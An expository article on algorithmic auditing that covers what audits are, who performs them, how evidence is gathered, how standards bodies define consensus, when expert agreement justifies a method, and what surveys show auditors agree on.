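# Professional Consensus and the Methods of Algorithmic Auditing

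## What an algorithmic audit is

An algorithmic audit assesses an algorithmic system, or the organisation behind it, against stated expectations in order to hold someone accountable. Auditors have examined hiring tools, facial recognition, scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and software that ranks social media posts. Some auditors work for the company that owns the system or for a firm it has hired. Others are journalists, academics, campaigners or regulators. Most writers treat "AI audit" and "algorithmic audit" as the same thing.

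Lawmakers have begun to require such audits. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using automated hiring tools without a bias audit, according to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which has enforced the law since July 2023. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo an outside audit every year.

The demand for algorithmic audits is much more settled than the methods for performing them. In *Auditing algorithms*, a 2022 discussion paper, the four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum wrote that the field lacked specific rules outside sectors such as health and aviation, and that auditors could enter the market with no check on their quality. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) still found no consensus on how to perform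 an audit. Where no rule exists, "best practice" mostly means what auditors have agreed on among themselves.

### The parts of an audit

For example, a company might receive thousands of job applications, use a model to score each CV, and have recruiters read only those above a cut-off. An audit of this system requires a target, stated expectations, evidence, a verdict, and a person or body that must act on the verdict. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) includes most of these in its definition of an audit as an independent check of a named target against stated expectations, for the sake of accountability.

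An audit needs a specific, real-world target. When Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies, they left out papers that tested only a hypothetical model the researchers had trained themselves. For the CV screener, the auditor could choose the model alone, the product the vendor sells, the training data, or the whole hiring process, including its recruiters and cut-off. The choice matters because a model that scores applicants even-handedly can still be part of a lopsided hiring process if one department sets its cut-off far higher than another.

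Expectations range from "the tool should be fair" to an exact number. American employment regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the "impact ratio" for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, which just meets the rule. If one fewer woman advanced, the tool would breach it.

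The evidence might be last year's application records, a test with invented CVs, or the minutes of the meeting where managers picked the cut-off. The auditor uses it to reach a verdict. Lam and colleagues insist on a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, because people who rely on an audit need to know what to do next.

Someone then has to act on the audit's findings, and this step is easily neglected. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* recounts how Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit, received a harsh report in 2020, and replied that it would not make every change the auditors called for. One campaigner described the recommendations, if nobody acted on them, as "a road map without a vehicle". Regulators can also fail at this step. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December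 2025 the New York State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement of its hiring-tool law "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews.

Computing researchers often use "audit" more loosely, to mean just the testing. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) adopts a definition in which an audit is the repeated, systematic querying of an algorithm to infer its inner workings, and its researchers queried Reddit's r/popular feed for 11 months. This definition doesn't require a standard that the system must meet or anyone to answer for the result. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) uses a definition closer to accountability, in which auditors look for harm to the rights and interests of the people a system affects.

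### Evaluations, impact assessments and certificates

An evaluation is a test of what a model or system does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation running it, and "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true. An audit can draw on both, but it must also give assurance, meaning a degree of confidence that others can place in the auditor's conclusion.

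*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) evaluated language models on pairs of CVs that were identical except for the applicant's name, so any gap in the outcome had to come from the name. The direction and size of the racial bias depended on which model was used, when its developer had trained it, and how it was prompted. The bias also changed sign across model generations. Testing the vendor's model with the tester's own prompt may therefore reveal little about the tool the company runs. Even a flawless test of that tool would not cover who chose the cut-off, whether recruiters overrule scores, or what happens after a complaint. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to treat one component as if it settled the question for the whole system and organisation.

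Much of what practitioners agreed on in 2026 concerns how to design, run and report model evaluations, which are only one part of an audit. Two auditors could agree completely on how to run the paired-CV test and still disagree about how large a gap is acceptable, or about who should be held responsible for it.

An impact assessment is forward-looking, and its result is open-ended. Lam and colleagues describe the output as a ranked and justified list of risks, which the organisation usually draws up itself. The German Marshall Fund notes that Canada's federal government requires one assessment at the start of a project's design phase and another before the system goes into production. An impact assessment of the CV screener might record that the model could penalise career breaks. An audit would test whether it does, and whether the effect is larger than some rule allows.

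Certification comes after an audit. An approved auditor states that a system is likely to meet a given standard, and outsiders rely on the statement without repeating the work. This requires that a standard already exist. DRCF also pointed out that certificates can become outdated, since some firms retrain their models weekly or even daily and earlier performance figures may no longer hold. A certificate also applies only to the use that was audited, so a model certified for screening sales assistants would need a separate certificate for screening nurses.

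### Who carries out the audit

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), which reports a survey of the field, sorts auditors by their contract with the audited organisation. First-party auditors are its own staff, second-party auditors are contractors, and third-party auditors have no contract with it.

Hiring tools supply examples of first-party and second-party audits. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. The finding became public in 2018, though companies seldom disclose first-party results. The recruitment company pymetrics brought in outside academics, who examined its code and ran it on deliberately biased data. The standard example of a third-party audit is ProPublica's 2016 investigation of a commercial reoffending score. The journalists found that the score more often wrongly flagged Black defendants than white defendants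 as likely to reoffend.

More independent auditors tend to have less access. The company's own staff can see everything but answer to the company. Outsiders with no contract choose their own questions but struggle to get information, and Birhane and colleagues note that companies may retaliate against them once they publish.

The labels themselves are a source of confusion. When pymetrics advertised its study as a "third-party audit", many members of the research community that had published it objected in an open letter, since the company had funded the work and its employees were among the authors. Different sources would label the same auditor of the CV screener in different ways:

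| Source | A firm the company hires and pays | Researchers with no contract and no inside access |
|---|---|---|
| *Who Audits the Auditors?* | Second-party auditor | Third-party auditor |
| Birhane and colleagues | Internal auditor | External auditor |
| Lam and colleagues | External auditor, given strong safeguards against conflicts of interest | Outside critics, whose work is not conventionally an audit |
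| Brundage and colleagues | Third-party auditor, given independence and deep access | Third-party assessors who lack the access an audit needs |

The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) adds another usage, in which a second-party audit is one that an organisation carries out on its supplier, as when the company inspects the vendor of its CV model, and a third-party audit is one done for certification or regulation. From here on, "third-party" means that the auditor has no contract with the audited organisation, except where a source uses the word more widely.

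### How auditors gather evidence

The most direct method is to read the code, but auditors rarely do. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) cite a review of 176 algorithm-auditing studies in which only one inspected source code directly. Access to code may also not be enough. When they audited the code that X, formerly Twitter, has released for its recommendation system, they found 13 places where it depends on a model, service, list or setting that the company had not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. In learned systems, code may also fail to reveal discrimination. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) notes that programmers rarely write discrimination into the code, but that it can emerge from the learning process. The CV screener's code would show that it takes in text and produces a score, but not that the model had learned to mark down graduates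 of a women's college.

Most auditors therefore study how a system behaves. In a scraping audit, they feed inputs to a system through its public interface and record the outputs. This works well when everyone sees the same output, as on r/popular. When a system adapts to each user, auditors often create simulated users, known as sock puppets. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal set up 100 automated accounts to see what TikTok would learn about them and then recommend. Scripted accounts are limited because they do not browse like people. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) uses AI agents to run the accounts and separates a simulated user's attributes from its behaviour, so that an auditor can change one and hold the other fixed. For the CV screener, the equivalent of a sock puppet is a fictitious applicant.

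Data from real users is realistic because volunteers bring their actual profiles and histories. But auditors have less control, because they cannot repeat a test on the same volunteer with a different history. Recruiting enough volunteers is also hard.

Auditors also review documents and conduct interviews, which the DRCF groups under "governance audit". They check whether the company has suitable policies and follows them, and whether the people who are supposed to oversee the system scrutinise its recommendations or just accept them. Tests from outside can reveal a problem, but they do not generally explain its cause or how to fix it. A serious audit of the CV screener would probably need application records, paired tests and a few long interviews with recruiters.

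### Standards for auditors, criteria for the audited

In financial auditing, accounting rules govern how a company presents its figures, and separate auditing standards govern how the auditor checks them. A company can break the accounting rules while its auditor fully follows the auditing standards, and the reverse can also happen.

Algorithmic audits have the same division between criteria and auditing standards. An audit criterion is a condition the audited party must meet. Lam and colleagues propose a "criterion audit" modeled on financial auditing. They require criteria to be verifiable, so that the auditor can reach an unambiguous opinion from obtainable evidence. "The screener treats applicants fairly" is not verifiable in this sense, but "No ethnic group's selection rate over the past twelve months fell below four-fifths of the highest group's rate" comes close. An auditing standard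 would govern which records the auditor uses, how the auditor treats applicants who did not state their ethnicity, and what goes in the report.

ISO's list of possible audit criteria includes laws, published standards and the organisation's own policies. An outsider learns less from a pass against a company's own policy than from a pass against the law. New York's hiring law is unusual in that it requires auditors to report impact ratios and defines how to calculate them, but sets no level that the ratios must reach. An employer whose tool produced a ratio of 0.5 could publish that figure and still meet the audit requirement.

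Finance developed this division of labour gradually. According to the German Marshall Fund, when England first required audits in the mid-nineteenth century, auditors had no uniform standards, set training or professional status. American accountants began to organise around 1900. After the stock market crash, federal laws of 1933 and 1934 required public companies to publish audited statements, and a 2002 law that followed the Enron scandal created a body to oversee the auditors themselves. Algorithmic auditing is near the start of that sequence. It is also harder in one respect, because a model can change after it is audited, while a company's accounts for last year usually do not. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate at the time of the audit may mislead within days or weeks.

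### Why shared methods matter

Without shared methods, two competent auditors can reach opposite verdicts on the same system. Suppose the CV screener advances 50 of 100 applicants from one ethnic group, 40 of 100 from a second, and three of four from a third. One auditor compares each group's rate with the highest rate, which is the third group's 0.75. The second group's ratio is then 0.4/0.75, or about 0.53, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule. Another auditor excludes the third group because four applicants are too few to give a meaningful rate, and compares the second group's rate with the first group's 0.5. That ratio is 0.8, so the tool passes.

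Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 bias audits published under the New York law up to early November 2024. The law requires auditors to compare each group with the most selected one, so no ratio should exceed 1. At least one ratio did in 54% of the audits, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups the rule allowed as the comparator. Auditors have far more room to disagree on questions that no law covers than on this single division, which the law defines for them.

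Shared methods also let others check the work. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) tried to repeat earlier audits of the platform, but one study's code was missing fundamental parts and another's was no longer accessible. The team had to reconstruct procedures from short descriptions in the published papers.

A reader learns almost nothing from the word "audited" alone. The auditor could have spent a week with the company's source code or an afternoon with its brochures. DRCF concluded that an audit without commonly agreed standards can offer advice but not assurance.

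That gap allows audit-washing, the use of a weak or misdescribed audit to make a system look acceptable. The German Marshall Fund compares it to greenwashing, where a firm claims environmental credit for cosmetic steps, and argues that a bad audit can be worse than none because it may excuse the harm it was meant to detect. HireVue, another seller of candidate-screening software, commissioned an audit from an outside firm and promoted the result. Critics said the company had misrepresented the findings, and anyone who wanted to compare its claims with the report first had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

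## What professional consensus means and whether it can justify a method

If auditors can offer only advice without agreed standards, they could remedy this by agreeing on some. But people use "consensus" for several kinds of agreement, and some of them are poor evidence that a method works.

### Four things called consensus

"Consensus" can mean common practice, majority opinion, the result of a structured expert procedure, or formal approval by a standards body. These can differ even on a narrow question, such as whether to leave out an ethnic group with only four applicants, the point on which the two auditors of the CV screener disagreed.

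Imagine a field of 100 auditors. Eighty follow the common practice of leaving small groups out, mostly because their template does so automatically. But in a poll, a majority of 55 say auditors should keep small groups in. Twenty auditors then join a Delphi study, a survey in rounds that lets participants see earlier answers and revise their own. By the last round, 16 of the 20 agree that auditors should report small groups in a separate table with a warning. Finally, a standards committee adopts the rule that the auditor "shall justify the exclusion of any group", which no faction dislikes enough to keep fighting. Someone could describe any of these four results as the profession's consensus.

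Common practice is what people do, and they may do it because of habit, price or software. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) warns people who write audit standards that fitting a standard to users' current practices can make it less effective.

A poll asks people what they think, but they may not all be answering the same question. In *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Boaz Miller describes the philosopher Steve Fuller's distinction between essential and accidental consensus. In an essential consensus, a group reaches agreement together, using shared standards of evidence. In an accidental one, people arrive at the same answer separately and for their own reasons. Some of the 55 auditors in the poll may think the law requires them to keep small groups in, and others may think that dropping small groups hides discrimination. A few may have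 thought the question was about small employers.

In a structured procedure, participants can respond to each other's reasons, and they usually answer anonymously, so a famous name carries less weight. But the organisers still choose the experts, the questions and the level of agreement that counts as consensus. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, call this threshold arbitrary. They add that facilitators summarise the answers between rounds, so the facilitators' framing affects what the panel sees next.

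### Formal consensus in standards bodies

Two standards bodies, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), define consensus in their shared committee rulebook as general agreement with two features (ISO/IEC, 2026). One is "the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The other is a process that tries to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus need not mean unanimity.

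Under the ISO/IEC rules, opposition counts as sustained only if opponents state their view at a minuted meeting and maintain it, the view is incompatible with what the rest of the committee accepts, and an important part of a concerned interest holds it. The committee's leaders decide case by case which interests are "concerned" and whether the opposition meets these conditions. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they don't have to succeed. Opponents can appeal but have no veto.

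National bodies later vote on the draft. To pass, it needs at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. If 40 participating members voted and nobody else did, a draft could pass with ten votes against.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) sets the rules for bodies that want their documents to become American National Standards. ANSI (2025) requires openness, meaning anyone with a direct and material interest can take part, without undue financial barriers. Due process gives each of these parties the right to state a position and its basis, have the committee consider it, and appeal. Lack of dominance means no single interest, person or organisation may control the process, and balance means the committee seeks members from different interest groups.

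Balance is the hardest of these to define. Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021), in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations*, found that it has no generally accepted definition and that standards bodies apply it in very different ways. Openness also doesn't help people who can't afford to participate. According to ANSI training slides (2025), some standards developers fund consumers' participation, but they aren't required to.

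These rules concern fair procedure. A committee can follow all of them without anyone testing whether the method in the draft finds faults. Jin and colleagues found that a forensic software standard written under ANSI's rules still allowed weak audits. Committee members may not even believe that the text is right. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), argues that consensus is a kind of acceptance rather than belief, in which members agree to treat a claim as the group's position and to reason from it, whatever they privately think. For example, an auditor who wanted a stricter rule on small groups might accept the committee's wording because a weak standard this year seems better than none.

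### The argument from consensus

Most people who rely on an audit can't test its methods themselves. An employer who reads that a method is "best practice" is taking the profession's word for it, so it is important to know when that is reasonable.

Miller proposes that a consensus probably reflects knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation of it. This means ruling out other explanations. The group may have been lucky, like someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock. Its members may share a bias or have misleading evidence. Or they may have agreed for reasons that have nothing to do with truth, such as protecting their status. Applied to an audit method, the argument needs five premises:

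1. Practitioners agree on the method.
2. They are competent to judge it.
3. They reached their judgements at least partly independently.
4. They agree because the method works, and not because it is convenient.
5. The method still fits the systems that auditors examine today.

If all five hold, the agreement is good evidence that the method works, though not proof.

### Whether practitioners really agree

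People can agree on a sentence while meaning different things by it. In 1994, a United Nations conference in Cairo produced a consensus document on population and development. One scholar whom Miller cites argues that the delegates reached consensus mainly by standardising demographic data, while leaving terms such as "reproductive rights" open to interpretation. Audit guidance is full of phrases that people could also agree on while reading them differently. Two auditors might both endorse testing on "representative data", though one means data resembling last year's applicants and the other means data resembling the local population.

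Experts may also hide their disagreements. In 1956, leading American geneticists issued a consensus report on the effects of atomic radiation, although they disagreed deeply about safe doses. According to the historical work that Miller draws on, they worried that physicists would otherwise take over the subject and thought the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty. Algorithmic auditors, who are still establishing themselves as a profession, could also be tempted to hide their disagreements.

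Agreement can be useful without being complete. Physicists dispute what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they use the same mathematics. Miller concludes that the consensus is real but covers only what the rival interpretations share. Auditors could likewise disagree about what discrimination is and still agree on how to calculate an impact ratio. Their consensus would then support only the calculation.

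A consensus also does not require everyone to agree, because a few dissenters are normal even when the case is strong. If each of 100 experts independently has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all 100 accept it is about 0.6%, and the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%.

A practical check is to give several auditors the same records and see whether they get the same result. The bias audits published in New York suggest that many would not, because auditors there disagreed about the comparison group even though the law specified it.

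### Whether they are competent

The mathematical case for trusting a majority comes from the Condorcet jury theorem. In its simplest form, the theorem applies to a question with two possible answers and voters who judge it independently. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more reliable than any single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows.

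The theorem also implies that if each auditor is more likely to be wrong than right, consulting more of them makes the majority less reliable. If 11 independent auditors each have a 40% chance of judging a method correctly, their majority is right about 25% of the time. Miller notes that it is often unclear how anyone would tell whether real experts are right more than half the time.

Auditors seldom find out whether they were right. A doctor who prescribes the wrong antibiotic will often see that the patient doesn't recover, but an auditor who passes a biased CV screener may never learn of the mistake, since rejected applicants rarely know why they were rejected. Years of experience may therefore make auditors more confident without making them more accurate.

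Competence also varies by question. A statistician may know how uncertain a selection rate is when it is based on four applicants, but not know whether recruiters follow the model's scores. An expert on measurement has no special authority on how much inequality is acceptable, since that is partly a dispute about values.

Some philosophers argue that laypeople have no better alternative than to trust experts. That is often true in an established science, where many people have tested the main claims. The argument is weaker in a young field. Examiners can also check auditors' competence more directly, by giving them systems whose faults the examiners already know.

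### Whether they judge independently

Suppose that 11 auditors judge whether a method works, and each has a 0.7 chance of being right. If they judge independently, the chance that at least six are right is:

Σ C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11−k), for k from 6 to 11, ≈ 0.92

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k auditors are right. The majority is therefore right about 92% of the time. But if all 11 copy their answer from one source that is right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as one auditor alone.

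Real professions fall in between. In the table below, some auditors follow one shared source and the rest judge independently. Each auditor still has a 0.7 chance of being right.

| Auditors following the shared source | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 3 of 11 | 86% |
| 5 of 11 | 73% |
| 6 or more of 11 | 70% |

Once six auditors follow the same source, they form a majority by themselves, and the other five can't change the result.

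If a method was equally likely to work or not beforehand, and 11 independent auditors, each right 70% of the time, all say that it works, the odds in its favour are (0.7/0.3)^11, or about 11,000 to 1. If they all copied one equally reliable source, the odds are only 7 to 3. The philosopher Alvin Goldman made the same point about the followers of a guru, whose agreement deserves no more credit than the guru's own opinion. As Miller explains Goldman's view, a second person's agreement carries weight only to the extent that the person is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false.

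Many auditors have probably read the same papers, used the same software and learned from the same few firms. An experiment by Speed and Metwally suggests that a shared literature can account for much of the agreement among experts. They took six published sources of expert consensus, on topics such as insomnia, concussion and low back pain, and asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the same questions. They told the model to use only public evidence from before each panel began or, where that date was unknown, from at least nine months before publication. It reproduced 95% of the experts' conclusions. If a model can predict a panel's conclusions from the literature, it is probably a mistake to count the panel's members as independent sources of evidence. However, the model may have been trained on the panels' published conclusions, and the instruction to use only earlier evidence may not have kept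 it from drawing on them.

The best reply is that a group's reliability does not strictly depend on its members being independent in Goldman's sense. People who argue with each other influence each other's views, but they also catch each other's mistakes. Members of large research groups divide up the work and rely on each other's results, and the group can still be more reliable than the same people working alone. The evidence on discussion is mixed. Miller cites some studies in which public argument moves groups towards the truth and others in which it makes them more extreme.

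For Miller, variety in the evidence matters most. If the same pattern appears under several types of microscope, it probably isn't an artefact of one of them. For the CV screener, one auditor might use paired CVs, a second might study last year's application records, and a third might interview recruiters. If all three find that the tool marks down women with career breaks, their agreement is good evidence, even if they trained together and see each other every day. Agreement among eleven auditors who all ran the same paired test with the same software would be much weaker evidence.

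### Whether they agree because the method works

For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical scientists agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. They were wrong, since bacteria cause many of them. Miller lists several reasons why the error lasted. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory in 1954, while its supporters had lower status. Accepted physiology suggested that bacteria couldn't survive in stomach acid. And drug companies sold antacids that patients took for years, while a course of antibiotics could cure them. In 1984, Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and then treated himself with antibiotics to support the bacterial theory.

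Philosophers disagree about how often consensus results from coinciding biases rather than knowledge. Aviezer Tucker argued that if a large group agrees without coercion, and no shared interest or ideology explains the agreement, then knowledge is the best explanation, because it would be too great a coincidence for many different biases to lead to the same conclusion. Miriam Solomon had already argued that scientific consensus often arises through such coincidences. Miller defends her view against Tucker's objections, arguing that people have so many interests that some are bound to coincide.

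In algorithmic auditing, parties with different interests could agree on a method because it is convenient for each of them. A vendor would like a test that doesn't require access to its training data, an auditor on a fixed fee would like one that takes a week, and a regulator with few staff would like a single number to check. All three could settle on the impact ratio, even if they distrust each other, without anyone asking how much discrimination it misses.

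The accounting scholar Michael Power raised a similar worry about auditing as a whole. *The Audit Society* describes how auditing grew rapidly in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, when medical, environmental, teaching and technology audits joined financial ones. Power traced this growth to political demands for accountability and control. According to the London School of Economics (LSE), where Power is a professor, the research found that auditing had spread because the nature of governance had changed. On this account, audits became popular because governments and managers needed to show that they were in control, so the spread of audits is not in itself evidence that they work.

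Power's book, subtitled *Rituals of Verification*, argued that people expect more of audits than audits can deliver, and that organisations reshape their work to make it easier to audit. As the title of a later article, *Auditing and the production of legitimacy* (Power, 2003), suggests, an audit makes an organisation look legitimate. It can do this whether or not the auditor would have noticed a problem. If so, auditors, their clients and regulators all benefit from having a recognised method, almost regardless of which method it is, and their agreement on one would be weak evidence that it finds faults.

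This is a strong argument against taking agreement at face value, but it doesn't show that audit methods fail, since a method can spread for political reasons and still work. Critics also wanted a fuller account of how the effects Power described persist and change. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) responds with a model centred on the audit trail, the records that let someone check what an organisation did. Power now sees these records as shaping the organisation that keeps them.

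Convenience is sometimes an acceptable reason to choose a method, because even an excellent test will mostly go unused if it costs a million pounds per system. But it is misleading to describe a method chosen to save money as if it had been chosen for its quality.

Miller's remedy is to look at who agrees as well as at the evidence. Suppose every study, of every type, found that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, but tobacco companies had funded all of them. The consensus would look suspect even if nobody could find a flaw in the studies. It would be more convincing if publicly funded researchers shared it. For an audit method, this means checking whether its supporters include people with no stake in its being cheap or lenient, such as academics, journalists who investigate these systems, and applicants' representatives. Jacob Stegenga, another philosopher, thinks rigorous ways of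 assessing evidence can be enough without social diversity. Miller says they disagree about whether rules alone can stop people from reading the evidence as they please. Miller's position seems safer for algorithmic auditing, where the rules for assessing evidence are still unsettled.

### Whether the method still fits

A consensus can be well founded but out of date. Reading source code can work well for a program whose rules someone wrote by hand, but much less well for a learned model like the CV screener. Auditors who learned their trade on older software could sincerely, competently and independently agree that code review comes first, and still be wrong when they audit a learned model.

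Agreement also tends to lag behind technology. Practitioners need time to try a method, compare results and write it down, and developers keep changing their systems in the meantime. Once a profession has endorsed something, critics find it harder to get their objections considered, as the bacterial theory's supporters did.

Some methods depend less on the technology than others. The logic of a paired test applies equally to a hand-written scoring rule, a language model, or a human recruiter. The details go out of date, such as how many times to repeat each test when a model may give different answers to the same CV. A profession could reasonably keep its agreement on the logic and reconsider the details for each new kind of system.

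### Other grounds for using a method

The most direct reason to trust a method is that it finds faults known to be there. Someone could make 40 copies of the CV screener, train a bias against women into 20 of them, and ask auditors who don't know which are which to apply the method. If they flag 18 of the biased copies and three of the clean ones, the method has a detection rate of 90% for these faults and a false alarm rate of 15%, neither of which a survey of practitioners can measure.

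Such a test covers only the faults that someone thought to plant, and a planted bias may be easier to find than one that came from years of hiring data. Someone also has to decide what counts as a fault. Most people would accept that marking down graduates of women's colleges is one, but they may disagree about marking down career breaks. So the evidence narrows what people have to agree on, but they still need some agreement.

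A legal mandate is a different kind of reason to use a method. Auditors must use the method the law prescribes, and a common method makes audits easier to compare even if another would have done as well. But a legislature can also require a poor method. Jin and colleagues cite studies of New York's hiring law that found audits could meet its requirements and still assess bias incompletely. An employer who follows the law can justify its audit to the regulator, but not necessarily to a rejected applicant.

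Acceptance by the people affected matters too. Job applicants have a claim to be heard about how auditors check a tool that decides their prospects, and they may know about problems that auditors overlook. A blind applicant might point out that the online form doesn't work with a screen reader, so some people drop out before the model scores them. Jin and colleagues recommend that standard writers work with people beyond the standard's intended users, partly to offset those users' wish for flexibility.

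Applicants' acceptance of a method is still weak evidence that it is accurate. They might trust a useless method because it sounds thorough, or reject a good one because they dislike automated hiring. Their approval is relevant to whether the audit is fair to them, but the test with planted faults is better evidence of whether it works.

### How medicine separates evidence from opinion

People in medicine have worked on a similar problem for decades. The 1992 article that launched evidence-based medicine recommended that doctors rely less on intuition, unsystematic experience and reasoning from bodily mechanisms, and more on clinical research. *Expertise in evidence-based medicine* (2018) describes the evidence pyramid that came to represent the movement, with randomised controlled trials usually at the top.

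Many guideline panels now use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates the quality of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* (2012) lists eight factors that affect the quality rating. Five can lower it: flaws in how researchers ran the studies, inconsistent results, evidence that applies only indirectly to the question, imprecise estimates, and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. Three can raise it: a strong association, an effect that grows with the dose, and likely distortions that would have hidden the effect rather than created it. The strength of the recommendation also depends on factors such as what patients value, so a panel can recommend something strongly while admitting that the evidence is poor.

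Medicine still relies on expert opinion. *Guideline-based quality indicators* (2019) found that more than 40% of the strong recommendations in Germany's S3 guidelines, the country's most rigorous class, were based only on the opinion of the guideline group. It suggested that this might be reasonable where evidence was scarce and the potential to improve care was large. *Utilization of expert opinion in infectious diseases clinical guidelines* (2024) examined 66 guidelines, 32 of which allowed expert opinion. Of the 1,465 recommendations in those 32 guidelines, 448 (about 30%) were based on expert opinion or on a grade of evidence that included it. Half of the 32 put expert opinion in the same grade as low-quality studies, so readers couldn't tell from that grade whether anyone had studied the question.

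An audit guide could easily avoid that last mistake by labeling each recommendation with its strength and the evidence behind it. "Run paired tests on the deployed tool" might be labeled "strong" and "detected planted bias in controlled trials", if someone had run such trials. "Interview at least five recruiters" might be labeled "strong" and "expert opinion only". Both could be good advice, but readers would know which to doubt first, and researchers would know what to test next.

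Grading still requires judgement. As Miller points out, different versions of medicine's evidence hierarchy can lead to different conclusions from the same studies, and some philosophers doubt the reasoning behind the hierarchy. Auditors would also have fewer controlled studies to grade, so many of their labels would be "expert opinion only" for some time.

Scholars also disagree about whether expert panels add anything to the evidence. For years, the US National Institutes of Health convened conferences to issue consensus statements on medical questions. Solomon argued that such a statement is premature when the evidence is insufficient and redundant when the evidence is clear, and that the conferences usually missed the brief period in between. Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel replied, in work that Miller summarises, that panels can answer questions on the border between science and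 policy that ordinary research doesn't address, and can explain their reasoning. One such question is how often to repeat the audit of a CV screener that its vendor retrains every week. Researchers could measure how quickly the results drift, but someone would still have to weigh the cost of another audit against the harm of finding a problem late.

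## What surveys and expert panels show auditors agree on

Auditors have few controlled studies of their methods, so claims about best practice rest mostly on what people say when asked. In 2022, three researchers published a survey of people in and around the field. In 2026, the Evals-Consensus initiative ran a Delphi study on AI evaluation. In both, participants agreed more readily on general principles than on details.

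### The 2022 field scan

For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Sasha Costanza-Chock, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini listed 438 people at 189 organisations who carried out algorithmic audits or did closely related work. They then interviewed ten leaders in the field, wrote a questionnaire based partly on those interviews, and sent it to contacts at all 189 organisations. They received 152 responses.

Only 56 of the 152 respondents had ever taken part in an audit. Most of the others were researchers or advocates, and three were regulators. The paper sometimes attributes its best-known result, 95% support for mandatory audits, to "AI auditors", but its chart of that result covers all 152 respondents. Most of the headline percentages therefore describe this wider group rather than auditors alone.

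The sample was also mostly Western. Ninety responses came from the United States, 18 from the European Union and 16 from the United Kingdom. Africa, Asia and South America each had one respondent, and Australia had none. The team worked in English and did not systematically look for auditors in every region.

The sample is also limited because the researchers looked for professional auditors. They didn't systematically include community-led audits, and they acknowledge they may have missed people who reject the word "audit", such as those who think impact assessments work better. People who consider audits a poor way to hold companies to account were probably less likely to be on the list, so the near-unanimous support for audits is less surprising than it looks.

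### Agreement on principles, division on details

Respondents agreed strongly on several broad questions, but they often split when the survey asked what a rule should contain.

| Question | Broad agreement | Division on the details |
|---|---|---|
| Should the law require audits? | 95% yes | 53% for high-stakes systems only, 42% for all systems |
| Should the law require disclosure of results? | 82% yes | 42% for full code, methods and outcomes, 39% for key metrics only |
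| Should the law define what an audit is? | None | 47% for an explicit definition, 53% for standards and guidelines only |
| Who should oversee audits? | 73% for several agencies, each covering its own industry | Not reported |
| Who is responsible for bias in a vendor's tool? | 86% for both the vendor and the client | Not reported |

Neither version of the disclosure rule had majority support among respondents, so a legislator who read only the 82% figure might wrongly think that the field had endorsed a particular law.

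However, the two camps are probably closer than they appear from these numbers. Most people who want companies to publish everything would presumably rather have key metrics than nothing, and most of those who want audits of all systems would accept a law that starts with high-stakes ones. If so, the 82% and the 95% measure support for a minimum. This is a guess, because respondents gave only the rule they preferred, not every rule they could accept.

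The almost even split over definitions came from two different fears about weak audits. Liz O'Sullivan, who then ran the audit firm Parity, worried that if the law required "audits" without defining them, disingenuous businesses would rush to sell them. Cathy O'Neil, who ran the audit firm ORCAA, worried that lawmakers would adopt too narrow a definition. They wanted much the same thing but disagreed about how companies would respond to each kind of law. New York's hiring law, which prescribes a single calculation, later gave O'Neil's worry some support.

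Overall percentages can also hide disagreement between groups. In the survey, 74% of respondents disagreed with the claim that bias audits should focus on unequal outcomes and needn't consider a system's code and methodology, but only 33% of first-party auditors and 38% of third-party auditors disagreed. The whole sample included only 12 first-party and 11 third-party auditors, so these two percentages are weak evidence about auditors in general. They're still a reason not to treat the 74% as the view of people who do audits.

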